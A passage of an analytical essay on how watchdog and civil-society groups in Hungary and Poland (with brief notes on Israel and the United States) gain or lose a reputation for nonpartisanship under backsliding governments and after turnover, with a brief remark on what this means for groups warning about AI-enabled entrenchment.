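# How pro-democracy groups keep or lose their nonpartisan standing: Hungary, Poland, Israel and the United States, with lessons for warnings about AI

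## What nonpartisan standing is and why backsliding puts it in doubt

A group has nonpartisan standing with an audience when that audience believes the group would make the same judgment whichever party was in power. This standing matters especially to private organizations that defend courts, elections and the press, because their work regularly brings them into conflict with governments. When an elected government starts to weaken those institutions, the organizations defending them repeatedly oppose the same party, and that party calls them partisan. Organizations in Hungary, Poland, Israel and the United States have all faced this accusation since 2010, and some have kept their reputations better than others.

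The wider process, democratic backsliding, is the gradual weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government. It usually happens through small changes in the law. In 2017, for example, under Poland's Law and Justice (PiS) government, a new law put a government-controlled body in charge of distributing funding for civil groups, including European Union money. The law did not close any groups, but it made money harder to obtain and let the government decide who received it. *Foreign Agents?* (Efrat and Yair 2024), a study of Israeli public opinion, cites the Polish law among its cases and explains that such measures cause little alarm because, unlike a coup, they look minor, and many voters will not see what they have to do with democracy.

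A watchdog group is a private, non-profit organization that monitors the government and, when it finds abuse, reports it, campaigns or sues. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union is one. Stefánia Kapronczay, who ran it when she contributed to Brechenmacher and Carothers's collection *Examining Civil Society Legitimacy* (2018), writes that human rights organizations like hers report on people in prisons, refugee camps and institutions for the disabled. They also hold the Hungarian state to the European Convention on Human Rights, which it chose to adopt.

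### Three meanings of "nonpartisan"

A group may call itself nonpartisan because of its legal status, its conduct or its reputation, and it can have one of these without the others.

Legal status concerns what the law lets a group do. US tax law, for example, forbids charities from backing candidates, and a charity that obeys is nonpartisan for tax purposes regardless of what anyone else thinks of it.

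A group acts in a nonpartisan way when it holds every party to the same standard. It does not have to be neutral about everything. In Brechenmacher and Carothers's collection, César Rodríguez-Garavito describes the approach of Dejusticia, the Colombian research and litigation group he then directed, as objective but not neutral. Dejusticia tries to weigh all the facts and points of view, and then openly sides with the victims of human rights violations. This approach is nonpartisan because Dejusticia denounces violations whatever the perpetrators' political affiliation.

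Reputation is what other people believe about a group's conduct, and it determines whether the group has nonpartisan standing. A group can lack that standing even when it is nonpartisan in the other two senses. In August 2017 a Kenyan regulator called for the closure of the African Centre for Open Governance, saying it had no registration certificate, and tax officials raided its offices. The allegations failed in court. But Kimani Njogu, who describes the case in the same collection, also reports that the label "foreign agent" had stuck to Kenyan rights groups and that the government accused some of them of siding with opposition candidates. They seemed partisan because parts of civil society had spoken out against politicians whom the International Criminal Court had indicted for crimes against humanity. This conduct was arguably even-handed, since a group can object to an indicted politician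 from any party, but speaking against particular candidates around an election comes close to taking sides. Hungarian groups likewise found that obeying the law and behaving ethically do not necessarily protect a group from politicized attack (Brechenmacher 2024, *Defending Civic Space in the United States*).

A government can vilify a group for years and persuade only people who already disliked the group, so an attack alone doesn't show that the group has lost standing. Whether it has depends on what a particular audience believes the group would do if another party governed. Nobody can observe that directly. The closest test is turnover, a change of governing party through an election, after which people can watch how the group treats the winners.

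### How an even standard produces lopsided criticism

Suppose a watchdog group objects every time a government removes a judge before the end of a term. If Party A does this nine times and Party B once, the group will criticize A nine times as often as B because it holds both to the same standard.

From outside, this looks the same as bias. Let *v* stand for the number of violations a party commits and *c* for the share of them that the group criticizes. The public sees only the products:

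(*v*<sub>A</sub> × *c*<sub>A</sub>) / (*v*<sub>B</sub> × *c*<sub>B</sub>) = 9

The ratio would be the same if A committed nine times as many violations and the group treated both parties alike, or if A committed three times as many and the group were three times as ready to complain about A. It would also be the same if both parties committed the same number and the group were nine times as ready to complain about A. A supporter of A can believe this last explanation, and counting the group's press releases can't disprove it. Time in office adds to the imbalance even if both parties are equally inclined to abuse power, because an opposition party doesn't have the power to remove judges.

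A measure of the violations that comes from outside the group would help. Research on social media offers a parallel. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, a study that began with 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 US election, argue that unbiased rules can still penalize one political side more if that side shares more misinformation. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, then used Community Notes instead of professional fact-checkers to identify misleading posts. Community Notes is a program on X (formerly Twitter) that flags a post as misleading only when a diverse set of users agrees that it is. It flagged 2.3 times as many posts by Republicans as by Democrats, and not because there were meaningfully more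 Republicans on the platform.

On Community Notes, a flag appears only after people of differing views agree, whereas a watchdog group writes its own standard. This difference matters to critics of such groups, since a group can apply a rule consistently and still have picked it because of whom it catches. A group that counts every government attack on a court, but never asks whether the court has taken powers that belong to parliament, will always find that the government is the offender. Supporters of Israel's 2023 plan to curb the courts made roughly this complaint about its opponents. Consistency does not answer the complaint, but a group could answer it better by showing that people who do not share its politics accept the standard, or that it has applied the standard to its own friends.

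This record matters to organizations that warn about AI because their warnings may concern entrenchment. Entrenchment is the use of public power by an incumbent party or leader to become hard to remove. The party in government is always the one best placed to use AI this way, so the warning will sound like an accusation against that party.

### The four charges

Governments that move against watchdog groups tend to make the same four charges, which Efrat and Yair take from Brechenmacher and Carothers: that the groups are unelected and do not represent the popular will; that they serve foreign interests; that they are partisan actors disguised as civic ones; and that they are a well-paid elite, often abroad, out of touch with ordinary citizens. Most of the contributors to Brechenmacher and Carothers work in or with such groups and wrote to defend them, but they also give good evidence that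 each charge can be true.

None of these groups is elected, and the dispute is over what follows from that. The Hungarian government, defending new restrictions on foreign-funded groups, said that "no one voted for a single civil organization." Kapronczay replies that companies also try to influence policy without a mandate, and that Hungary had had no law on lobbying in force since 2012. Brechenmacher (2019), in *Civil Society Legitimacy in Question*, adds that the same government claimed its mandate from elections it was making less competitive.

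When a group is accused of serving foreign interests, anyone can check where its money comes from, but it is much harder to establish whether the money buys the agenda. Youssef Cherif, writing in Brechenmacher and Carothers's collection, concedes that many Tunisian groups owe their existence to foreign donors and prefer them to local ones because foreign donors pay far better. A health-rights organization in Guatemala refused all government funding to stay independent, and ended up wholly dependent on international grants. Governments often respond with a foreign-funding law, which labels, taxes or restricts groups because they receive money from abroad. Under Israel's law of 2016, a group that gets most of its funding from foreign governments must say so prominently in its publications. Supporters called this transparency, but Efrat and Yair point out that the law applied mostly to liberal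 groups and left out conservative ones whose foreign money came from private donors.

Some groups have been partisan, or close to it. In Thailand in the early 2000s, union activists and development organizations joined the traditional elites against Thaksin Shinawatra, an elected prime minister who was becoming more autocratic. The 2006 military coup came out of that coalition. Janjira Sombatpoonsiri, who describes this in Brechenmacher and Carothers's collection, writes that pro-democracy groups felt betrayed and that many of their members went over to Thaksin's side. In Guatemala, some officials had used civic groups to launch their political careers. The groups they left behind often lost credibility, and politicians then accused every civic group of being a political project, which also hurt groups that had not been used this way.

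On the charge of elitism, Cherif describes Tunisian groups that had to spend large foreign grants quickly and did so on pointless conferences in expensive hotels, while some of their younger staff showed off their travels on Instagram. The Guatemalan health group faced a milder version of the charge when it sent urban, internationally educated experts to present its data on failing rural clinics. Officials answered that the experts were not from indigenous communities and had no standing to speak for them. The group then trained representatives elected by the communities instead.

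Only the accusation of disguised partisanship bears directly on nonpartisan standing, but there is reason to think that it also explains much of the effect of the others. Viktor Orbán, then Hungary's prime minister, complained in 2014 that foreigners were funding "paid political activists." Kapronczay thinks that most listeners focused on "paid" when they should have focused on "political activists." Many Hungarian organizations took foreign money, but friendly media vilified only the few that encouraged active citizenship and held the government to account, and she believed that her own group would have remained a target even if all its money had come from Hungarians. In Efrat and Yair's experiment in Israel, a group's ideology also affected opinion of it much more than the source of its funds did.

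### Whose trust

Brechenmacher observes that the same organization can look legitimate to one part of the public and suspect to another, so a claim that a group has "lost credibility" means little unless we know with whom. At least six audiences matter, and they can give a group different things.

Voters who support the governing party determine how much support the government loses by attacking the group. If they think the group is partisan, the government loses almost none. Opposition voters supply members, donations and marchers. Their trust is easier to win while the group is criticizing a government they dislike, and a group surrounded by them may wrongly assume that the rest of the public trusts it too. Judges decide whether a restriction on the group stands, and they can rule for an organization that much of the country distrusts. Officials, including legislators, control registration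 and access. Their views matter most when a hostile bill is under consideration. Brechenmacher notes that allies are easier to find in the opposition, but that defeating such a bill usually takes some votes from the governing party. Donors provide money. Foreign bodies, such as the institutions of the European Union, can put pressure on a government, but this risks confirming the charge that the group serves foreigners.

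The same conduct may please one audience and put off another. Dejusticia's allies in social movements have asked it to sign statements that went beyond the evidence, while its academic colleagues were puzzled that it campaigned at all. In Turkey, links with the state often raise a group's legitimacy with the public, according to Özge Zihnioğlu in Brechenmacher and Carothers's collection. In rural Guatemala, where people had come to see civic groups as profiteers living off government contracts, groups earned trust by refusing the state's money.

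### The four countries

**Hungary.** Orbán's party, Fidesz, governed from 2010 to 2026. *How Is Hungary's New Government Doing?* (Carothers, 2026) describes how Fidesz used a parliamentary majority of more than two-thirds to build a system of power and patronage that would outlast its time in office. Péter Magyar's new party, Tisza, defeated Fidesz in April 2026. Magyar became prime minister in May with his own two-thirds majority and has since closed the Sovereignty Protection Office, which Fidesz had set up to pressure non-governmental groups.

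**Poland.** PiS governed from 2015 to 2023 and clashed with watchdog groups mainly over control of the courts. Donald Tusk has been prime minister since December 2023, but President Karol Nawrocki, a PiS ally, can veto his legislation. Nawrocki has vetoed a government bill to settle the status of judges appointed under disputed rules, as Notes From Poland reported in *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026).

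**Israel.** Right-wing coalitions, nearly all led by Benjamin Netanyahu, have governed for most of the time since 2009. In 2023 his government proposed reducing the powers and independence of the courts. After the election of autumn 2026, 67 of the 120 members of parliament recommended Gadi Eisenkot for prime minister (Azulay, 2026, *After meeting Netanyahu, Herzog to task Eisenkot with forming government*). Eisenkot announced on 6 December that he had formed a government (The Jerusalem Post, 2026, *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates*), but parliament had yet to approve it and Netanyahu was still in office.

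**United States.** Donald Trump was president from 2017 to 2021 and has been again since January 2025, with Joe Biden in between. Americans disagree, largely by party, about whether their country belongs on this list. Before the 2024 election, Brechenmacher had already pointed to new state restrictions on protest and congressional investigations of non-profits that register voters. The presidency changed party in 2017, 2021 and 2025, which gave American watchdog groups chances to show how they treat both sides, chances that Hungarian groups did not have during sixteen years under one government.

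## Hungary: watchdogs under a hostile government, and after its defeat

Three Hungarian watchdog groups drew much of the Fidesz government's hostility. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, founded in 1989, gives free legal help to refugees, prisoners and people with complaints against the police. The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union, known in Hungary as TASZ, brings civil rights cases, and Transparency International Hungary investigates corruption.

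### Three laws and a bill

Márta Pardavi, co-chair of the Helsinki Committee, gives these groups' side of the story in Verfassungsblog's *Rebuilding Hungary's Civic Space* (2026). Media friendly to the government began attacking them in 2014, and the first law followed in 2017. It required organizations with substantial foreign income to register as "foreign-funded organisations," and was the first such law in the European Union. The EU's Court of Justice ruled against it in 2020 because EU law protects freedom of association. The government took more than ten months to repeal the law, then passed a replacement that let the State Audit Office inspect civil groups and publish conclusions they could not challenge in court.

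The "Stop Soros" law of June 2018 was named after George Soros, the Hungarian-born financier whose foundations supported many of the groups. The law made it a crime to assist asylum-seekers, in wording vague enough to cover lawyers who gave them legal aid, a large part of the Helsinki Committee's work. The Court of Justice ruled against this law also, in November 2021. The government did not change the criminal code until December 2022, and in Pardavi's view the new wording still frightened people away from helping. A 25 percent tax on organizations that "support illegal immigration" also dates from 2018, but Móra (2025), in *Monitoring Action for Civic Space Country Report, 2025*, notes that the state has never applied it. Veronika Móra works for Ökotárs, a foundation that the government also targeted.

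The Sovereignty Protection Office grew out of the 2022 election. Péter Márki-Zay, the opposition's candidate for prime minister, disclosed how much money his campaign had received from abroad, and Fidesz called this the most serious party-financing scandal ever. Investigators found no breach of the law, according to Telex's *A farewell to Hungary's most harmful state institution* (2026), an openly hostile article by a news site that the Office had attacked. An act of December 2023 made using foreign money in political campaigns punishable by prison. It also created the Office, which opened in February 2024 to investigate people and organizations suspected of serving foreign interests.

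The Office could not fine or close anyone. Instead, it published reports against groups including Transparency International Hungary, Ökotárs and the investigative news site Átlátszó. Hungarian groups challenged the law before the Constitutional Court without success. Átlátszó sued the Office for defamation and won at first instance in December 2025. In February 2026 an advocate general, who advises the EU's Court of Justice, concluded that the Office's mandate infringed fundamental rights, but the court had still not ruled when the Hungarian parliament voted to abolish the Office, as Human Rights Watch's *Hungary's Sovereignty Protection Office Abolished* (2026) explains.

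The bill on the "transparency of public life," which a Fidesz legislator introduced in May 2025, went much further. It would have let the government list any organization, on the Office's recommendation, for reasons as vague as "influencing public life." A listed group would have needed the tax authority's permission to receive foreign support and faced a fine of 25 times the value of anything it took without it. Its Hungarian donors would have had to declare in writing that their gifts did not come from abroad. The bill offered no legal remedy against the listing. About 300 civil groups and 60 media outlets signed a protest, judges and trade unions condemned the bill, bankers objected and, by Móra's account, Fidesz itself was divided. On 4 June the leader of Fidesz's parliamentary group postponed the debate, and the bill never passed. Fidesz gave no official reason, so it is not known which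 of these objections influenced the decision.

The European judges sided with the groups each time they ruled, but the campaign also did harm that court rulings could not repair. Telex points out that a company will hesitate to advertise in a newspaper that the state calls a foreign agent. Móra reports, on anecdotal evidence, that local groups avoided certain subjects and other organizations, because in the countryside an activist could lose a public-sector job. The accusation could deter people who didn't believe it, if they thought it risky to be seen with the accused. Even Gergely Gulyás, the minister who headed Orbán's office, admitted several times that he had not read the Office's reports.

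### The case against the groups

Fidesz had civil organizations on its own side. The best known is CÖF, the Civil Alliance Forum, which organizes the pro-government rallies called Peace Marches with its foundation, CÖKA. Hungary Today's *Foreign-Funded NGOs Threaten Hungary's Sovereignty and 2026 Elections* (2025) describes a press conference CÖF held in June 2025. Its spokesperson Zoltán Lomnici Jr. said that CÖF had examined the accounts of the best-known groups and would report several abuses to the Sovereignty Protection Office. He said the rule of law that Brussels cherished meant that the law had to bind everyone. His colleague Norbert Heizler called Átlátszó a "pseudo-civil" organization that served foreign interests and helped opposition parties. He listed its grants, including about €208,000 from Soros's Open Society and €48,000 through USAID, the American aid agency. He said that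 CÖF's foundation got its money from the private sector through banks and that no public funds went into the Peace March.

Much of this argument rests on facts that the groups concede. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee states in its *2025 Impact Report* that Hungarian human rights groups get the vast majority of their funding from abroad, including from the EU and UN. Voters re-elected Fidesz three times, and its refusal to admit asylum-seekers was central to its appeal. Groups that depended on foreign grants then went to courts in Luxembourg and Strasbourg to overturn that policy. A Hungarian could accept that every one of those judgments was legally correct and still ask who had set the plaintiffs' priorities. The 2022 campaign had also shown that foreign money could reach a Hungarian election, whether or not anyone had broken the law.

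CÖF's case is weaker because it did not apply the same test to its allies. Six watchdog groups point out in a joint election report, published in April by the Hungarian Helsinki Committee (2026), that the 2026 Peace March was joined to a publicly funded state ceremony and that one of the march's prominent officers was on Fidesz's national list of candidates. Móra cites investigative journalists who found that most state grants for civil groups went to organizations that local figures in the governing party had founded or led. Groups critical of the government could apply for these grants but never received any, so the government was partly responsible for the dependence on foreign donors that it complained about.

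### What the groups did, and whom it convinced

In 2025 the Helsinki Committee gave free legal help to 2,588 people. They included refugees from Ukraine, two teachers who had called for an inquiry into sexual abuse at their school, and a prisoner with one leg who had to use stairs without a handrail. Little of this work has any obvious connection with a party, and the Committee could still win changes from the state on such matters. After seven years of research, lawsuits and lobbying by the Committee, the law was changed in March 2025, while Fidesz was in power, to let most prisoners hug their partners and children during visits. Other help was easier to see as partisan, though the Committee might well have given it to any party. When a leak exposed the personal data of hundreds of thousands of Tisza supporters, the Committee published a template for complaints to the police.

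One of the Committee's lawsuits concerned its nonpartisan standing. A deputy justice minister had accused it of staying silent about police brutality after the mass demonstrations of 23 October 2006, when the left governed. The Committee sued, and the final judgment held that the ministry had damaged the Committee's reputation with a false claim. The ministry had to apologize and pay one million forints, about €2,800. This was as close as any of these groups came, before 2026, to independent confirmation of how it had treated a left-wing government. But the judgment took years, and people who had heard the accusation may never have heard about the apology.

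The groups also took their evidence to European institutions. In September 2025 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe (PACE), which brings together legislators from 46 countries, called on Hungary to shut down the Sovereignty Protection Office, as the Committee had recommended. PACE's election observers later thanked the Committee, TASZ, Transparency International Hungary and others for "sharing balanced information in a highly sensitive and complex environment." Foreign legislators clearly trusted these groups, but that did not make Fidesz voters trust them.

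Publishing their funding helped the groups less than one might expect. Hungarian law requires civil organizations to publish yearly accounts, and Telex says it discloses more than the law demands, but the Office presented the published figures as scandalous revelations. Money from Hungarians protects groups better than open accounts do. Taxpayers may assign 1 percent of their income tax to a civil group, and Móra reports that human rights organizations receive significant amounts this way. A person's background may protect better than either. *Hungary's new opportunity for democracy*, by the civil society alliance CIVICUS, argues that the "foreign-funded" label hurt the opposition coalition in 2022 but did not stick to Magyar, a conservative and former Fidesz insider.

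### Two ways to guard an election

Hungarian law makes it hard to monitor an election without a party's help. Only international organizations may observe the vote. A Hungarian who wants to be present in the polling station must join the committee that counts the ballots, either as a party's delegate or as an official appointee. The Kúria, the supreme court, hears election complaints only from those directly affected, so a watchdog group often needs a candidate or party to bring the case. TASZ ran into this problem when it tried to challenge the use of children in campaigning.

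The professional watchdogs relied on documentation. Four months before the election, the Hungarian Helsinki Committee set out the dangers in its *Threat Assessment of the 2026 Hungarian Parliamentary Elections* (2025), and closer to the vote it warned of possible large-scale vote buying and intimidation. Pro-government writers took such warnings as preparation for disputing the result. The pro-government think tank Alapjogokért Központ, in *Hogyan építi a baloldal a választási csalás mítoszát* ("How the Left Builds the Myth of Election Fraud"), accused "civil organizations" and Tisza of promoting a story that had no legal basis and had also circulated before earlier elections. Hungarian Conservative's *The Myth of 'Rigged' Elections in Hungary* objected that critics, including the Committee, were questioning the election long before it took place.

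Orbán lost and conceded. After the vote, the Committee and TASZ joined four other organizations (20k – Free Vote, K-Monitor, Mérték Media Monitor and Political Capital) in a common assessment. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Hungarian Citizen Election Report 2026* (2026) describes "systemic inequalities" in the campaign but a largely orderly election day. The six groups' hotlines and reporting app had logged several hundred reports and questions, mostly about procedural and technical failings, and the groups concluded that the irregularities could not have significantly affected the result. On the voting itself, the skeptics had been closer to the truth than the darkest warnings. The groups' main complaint was that Fidesz had used public money, state companies and public media for its campaign in the months before the vote. International observers agreed. The *Statement of Preliminary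 Findings and Conclusions* (2026) from ODIHR, the election office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, describes an efficiently run election that offered a genuine choice, but in which "there was no level playing field."

The six groups also criticized Fidesz's opponents. They found that no party with a national list, including Tisza, had kept a public, regularly updated account of its campaign spending, and that independent media leaned slightly toward the opposition. They also called the electoral system heavily distorting when it had just given Tisza 71 percent of the seats for 53 percent of the vote. Their tone was less balanced than these criticisms. The full Hungarian text refers to the "Orbán regime" and its "information machine," and explains why it collapsed. Few Fidesz voters would consider that neutral, however sound the findings.

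DE Action Community, a new organization, tried to stop the abuses before they happened. Its film *The Price of a Vote*, released less than three weeks before the election, accused Fidesz of buying and extorting votes in poor villages. In more than 60 interviews across ten counties, people told the makers of mayors and local officials who threatened to take away public work, free firewood or even children from families who voted the wrong way. Telex's *Independent documentary accuses Orbán government of mass voter intimidation* (2026) cautions that the film relied on testimony and did not show any documented case of abuse. It adds that the film also included claims, without tangible evidence, that votes were bought under the left-wing government of the 2000s and that the opposition used similar methods in 2022. Including those claims gave Fidesz voters some reason to take the film seriously.

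DE then recruited volunteers to watch the polling stations where it expected trouble. Folsz (2026), in *Civic Mobilization to Defend Electoral Integrity in Hungary*, reports over 2,400 volunteers at about 500 stations in some 150 localities. DE's leader, Áron Tímár, put the number at 2,100 in Átlátszó's *Vampires don't like sunlight* (2026). Before the election, DE wrote to mayors and spoke directly to the brokers who paid for votes, to let them know someone would be watching. On election day the volunteers, often in groups of ten, filmed what they saw. They did not wear bright vests because, Tímár said, people are more afraid when they don't know who is approaching. He said that in the town of Tiszavasvári, the vote buying stopped after residents mistook a lone man on a Harley for a police officer.

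Hanna Folsz, a political scientist at Stanford, judges the effort highly effective. In the targeted places Fidesz did worse than expected, turnout was lower, and the sudden jumps in turnout that occur when brokers bus in voters largely disappeared. The disappearance of the jumps is the strongest evidence, since a national swing against Fidesz would not by itself remove them. But other factors may also have contributed. DE had chosen these stations because their earlier results looked suspicious, Tisza sent its own monitors to stations that DE had identified, and the brokers could see that the government might fall. Tímár himself said that brokers preferred to keep the money once they realized they might never have to account for it. Folsz also thinks that DE likely helped Tisza win its two-thirds majority. Tisza had eight seats to spare, so DE would have had to change the result in about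 nine to make the difference.

DE reached far more people than the six groups did. Its film had 2.2 million views before the election, in which 6.4 million people voted. DE also gave up any claim to neutrality. According to Folsz, it sought to mobilize voters against Fidesz and coordinated its monitoring with Tisza, which put another 2,000 people at polling stations. DE had little to lose, because the film was its first project and it had no reputation with Fidesz voters. Its local helpers faced a more serious risk. After the election, three men in Nyírlugos attacked a volunteer and hit him on the head with a hoe.

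The six groups made the opposite trade-off. Their report came too late to change any votes, but foreign observers had independently reached similar conclusions. The groups could also use the same method for their next report under a Tisza government.

TASZ signed the joint assessment and also worked with DE, whose volunteers took a training program that TASZ had helped to develop. TASZ organized legal action over abuses the volunteers recorded. Training observers and representing victims is ordinary work for a civil liberties group, which can do it without sharing its partner's aims. Still, a Fidesz supporter could suspect TASZ of ties to Tisza through DE. TASZ could best answer that suspicion by offering the same training and legal support to volunteers who want to catch Tisza's mayors buying votes.

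### After the turnover

Magyar began his premiership on 9 May 2026 by apologizing to the civil activists, journalists, teachers and health workers whom the state had harassed for speaking out. On 30 June parliament voted overwhelmingly to abolish the Sovereignty Protection Office. Civil groups now had reasons to be grateful to the new government. According to Pardavi, Civilizáció, a coalition of more than fifty organizations, also wants it to repeal the remaining restrictive laws, award public grants through open competition, and consult properly on new legislation. She says that civil groups should support the aims of reform while holding the reformers to democratic standards. These two roles can conflict, since a group that hopes to win a grant or be consulted has a reason to withhold criticism.

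The Helsinki Committee publicly criticized Magyar five weeks after the apology. In mid-June he had told parliament that Fidesz had planned to build a "migrant camp" near the village of Vitnyéd, and the Committee responded the next day, as Népszava's *Bírálja Magyar Pétert a Magyar Helsinki Bizottság a migránsozás miatt* (2026) reports. It said that asylum was a matter of practical problems and human lives, not political slogans, and that Hungary could end the EU's fine of a million euros a day by creating a lawful, controlled and humane asylum system. The Committee had fought Orbán over the same subject for years. The subject was also unpopular, so it is hard to see the criticism as a bid for favor with Tisza's voters.

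In July the Hungarian branch of Amnesty International warned against the government's plan to choose a new Constitutional Court judge by a fast-track procedure. Right-wing media in Poland eagerly took up the warning. Do Rzeczy's *Magyar idzie śladem Orbana?* (2026) asks whether Magyar is following in Orbán's footsteps, and Niezalezna.pl's *″Rewolucja″ Magyara na Węgrzech. Krytykuje go już nawet Amnesty International* (2026) says that "even" Amnesty now criticizes him. The word "even" shows that these outlets valued the criticism because they assumed Amnesty was on Magyar's side. They treated Amnesty as an against-interest messenger, a speaker whose message harms the side it is known to favor. People can believe such a speaker on one occasion without seeing it as nonpartisan. The outlets are also Polish, so their headlines don't show what Fidesz voters in Hungary think.

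In June Hungary's new government planned to remove the president and the head of the Constitutional Court, both elected by Fidesz's majority, through a hurried constitutional amendment. Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) objects that the plan lacked due process safeguards. The group was defending the procedural rights of its former opponents' appointees, which is strong evidence that it applies the same standard to both sides. Human Rights Watch's later *Hungary's Parliament Adds Safeguards to Asset Recovery Office* (2026) credits parliament with improving a new body that has broad powers to investigate the misuse of public assets. A month after that, Human Rights Watch's *Hungary Extends Abusive Migration State of Emergency* (2026) criticizes the government for prolonging until 31 December an emergency regime that Orbán had introduced in 2016. In October one of the organization's vice-presidents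 still called the government open to cooperation but said it would have to be judged by results, according to Euronews' *Human Rights Watch-alelnök* (2026).

Recruitment into government could undo some of this. Magyar appointed Kriszta Bódis, a documentary filmmaker and social activist, as commissioner for social welfare strategy, according to the Polish research institute OSW. Given her background, the appointment is weak evidence about groups that sue the state. If lawyers from the Helsinki Committee or TASZ took similar posts, Fidesz could present the appointments as a reward for sixteen years of opposition, and the lawyers' former colleagues would find it harder to show that they judged the new ministers as strictly as the old ones.

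## Poland: judges, lawyers and street movements before and after 2023

In Poland, people who had campaigned to defend the courts have already moved into government. When Donald Tusk's coalition replaced Law and Justice (PiS) in December 2023, its justice minister and one of his deputies came from the circle of lawyers who had fought PiS over judicial independence. Poland also has a longer record than Hungary because its groups have spent almost three years under a government that most of their supporters wanted, after eight years under one that those supporters opposed.

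The Committee for the Defence of Democracy (KOD) was a mass movement that organized marches, while the judges' association Iustitia and the lawyers of Free Courts relied more on legal cases, public education and European courts. The Helsinki Foundation for Human Rights has monitored Polish governments since 1990 and worked on issues concerning the courts long before PiS came to power.

### A protest against the other side's judges

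The conflict over the courts began before PiS took office. In 2015 the outgoing parliamentary majority, led by Tusk's party Civic Platform (PO), changed the law and elected five judges to the Constitutional Tribunal, which reviews legislation. Two of the five were chosen for seats that would become vacant only after the coming election. *Civil Society Organizations for and with the Courts and Judges* (Bojarski 2021) reports that only the Helsinki Foundation openly objected while parliament was consulting on the law. A coalition of groups that had monitored every appointment to the Tribunal since 2006 also complained that the procedure was too fast and opaque. Legal academics kept quiet. The Tribunal later ruled the move unconstitutional.

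PiS won the election, and its majority annulled all five choices and elected its own judges. Three of the new judges took seats that the previous parliament had filled lawfully. The groups protested again, and this time far more people joined them.

The foundation's 2015 objection criticized PO while PO governed, which makes it the best evidence from before the turnover that a Polish group applied the same rule to both sides. But the objection was an opinion submitted to a parliamentary consultation. Legislators and lawyers read those, and few PiS voters would have heard of it.

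Łukasz Bojarski was involved in the events he studies. He worked for the Helsinki Foundation, sat on the National Council of the Judiciary, which nominates judges, and in 2018 helped found a committee to defend judges under attack. His study deliberately leaves out the smaller number of organizations that supported PiS's changes, such as the conservative legal institute Ordo Iuris. It is most useful for its account of what the groups did and for what he concedes about the courts.

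### KOD and its founder's invoices

KOD formed in November 2015 and within weeks was leading mass protests over the Tribunal. It was formally independent of political parties, but *Democracy After Illiberalism* (Bill and Stanley, 2025) describes how opposition politicians joined its marches, spoke at them and used them to campaign against PiS. By late 2016, KOD, the opposition and much of the mainstream media were working together. When PiS restricted reporting from parliament that winter, opposition members occupied the building while protesters filled the streets. PiS voters therefore had little reason to expect KOD to march against a PO government.

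KOD then lost support among its own side over payments to its leader's company. Mateusz Kijowski, a computer specialist who had started the movement on Facebook, insisted that he took no money for leading it. In January 2017 the Polish press reported that about 91,000 zlotys ($22,000) from public collections had gone to his company, according to the Associated Press' *Funds from Polish protest movement went to leader's firm*. The Associated Press also reported that other members of KOD's board had blocked a payment of another 15,000 zlotys. Prosecutors later put the amount his company had received at 121,000 zlotys and accused him of billing KOD for IT services he had never provided. In March 2018 they charged Kijowski and the former treasurer with fraud. Kijowski said that he had done the work and that the authorities were targeting him for his activism, according to Fox News' *Polish anti-government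 activists charged with fraud*.

He had some reason to be suspicious, because the prosecutors answered to a PiS justice minister. But PiS did not invent the problem, since the press had raised the matter first and KOD's own board had stopped one of the payments.

The invoices mattered most to the people who had marched and put money in the collection boxes, though they had no bearing on whether KOD would treat both parties alike. Pulse Kenya's *Country charges protest leader with embezzlement* says that the movement "lost steam" after the allegations, while the Associated Press calls the investigation part of the reason for its decline.

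### The July 2017 protests

On 12 July 2017 parliament passed new laws on the ordinary courts and the National Council of the Judiciary. At 11:30 that night a 130-page bill appeared on its website. The bill would in effect have dissolved the existing Supreme Court. The justice ministry had written it, but PiS legislators submitted it as their own, which let the government skip the usual consultations.

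Opponents began planning that same night. On 16 July the judges' association Iustitia held a protest called the Chain of Lights in front of the Supreme Court, together with Akcja Demokracja ("Democracy Action"), a campaigning group that had not worked on the courts before 2015. The protest differed in character from KOD's marches because judges were among the hosts, and the Polish constitution forbids judges to belong to a party. Its main symbols were also nonpartisan. Akcja Demokracja displayed the words "This is our court" on the wall of the building, a slogan that a PiS voter could also have used.

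The protest spread to hundreds of places, where people gathered outside their local courts for several days. Bojarski writes that hundreds of thousands defended the Supreme Court. The lower house nevertheless passed the bill in three days, and the Senate approved it at two in the morning on 22 July. President Andrzej Duda, a PiS ally, then vetoed the laws on the Supreme Court and the National Council but signed the one on the ordinary courts.

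The victory was partial, and within months parliament passed amended versions of both vetoed laws. In 2018 PiS's majority dismissed and replaced the judges on the National Council. Two new chambers of the Supreme Court opened the same year, made up entirely of judges the new Council had recommended. Poles call judges appointed this way "neo-judges."

Bojarski gives the groups much of the credit for the Supreme Court resisting for years when PiS had quickly taken over the Constitutional Tribunal, but he admits that this is hard to prove. The groups had campaigned for the Tribunal too, and volunteers had explained its work at demonstrations, but they had rarely drawn a crowd. The Supreme Court bill was also a much cruder measure, and Duda may have had his own reasons for refusing to give a justice minister so much power.

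The protests did not visibly reduce support for PiS either. Its share of the vote rose from 38 percent in 2015 to 44 percent in 2019. Bill and Stanley think many voters saw no serious threat to democracy and liked the government's new family benefits. Some of those voters may have thought the protesters were sincere, so the result is weak evidence of the groups' standing with them.

### What judges and groups did for each other

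Four lawyers founded Free Courts during the protests of July 2017. They started with short films in which well-known people explained why independent courts matter, and the initiative soon grew much larger. In June 2018 eight organizations set up the Justice Defence Committee (KOS), which Bojarski co-founded. It became the main place where judges' associations, lawyers and activists planned together. Its lawyers defended judges and prosecutors free of charge in disciplinary cases. KOS also arranged psychological help, still a taboo subject among Polish lawyers. When state media attacked a small-town judge over a ruling, a widely respected person might phone the judge to offer support. Lawyers from the groups also prepared cases for the EU's Court of Justice and the European Court of Human Rights.

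The cooperation changed how judges dealt with the public. Before 2015 most had kept the public at a distance. Małgorzata Gersdorf, president of the Supreme Court, had refused to disclose some of the court's spending until a civic foundation sued and won. When they came under attack, she and some colleagues went out to speak to the protesters, and some judges began to explain their decisions to the public in writing. Akcja Demokracja sent judges postcards asking them to keep their posts, and members of another movement, Obywatele RP, greeted them outside the Supreme Court with a banner that read "Stay." Bojarski says some judges who had meant to resign stayed because of these appeals.

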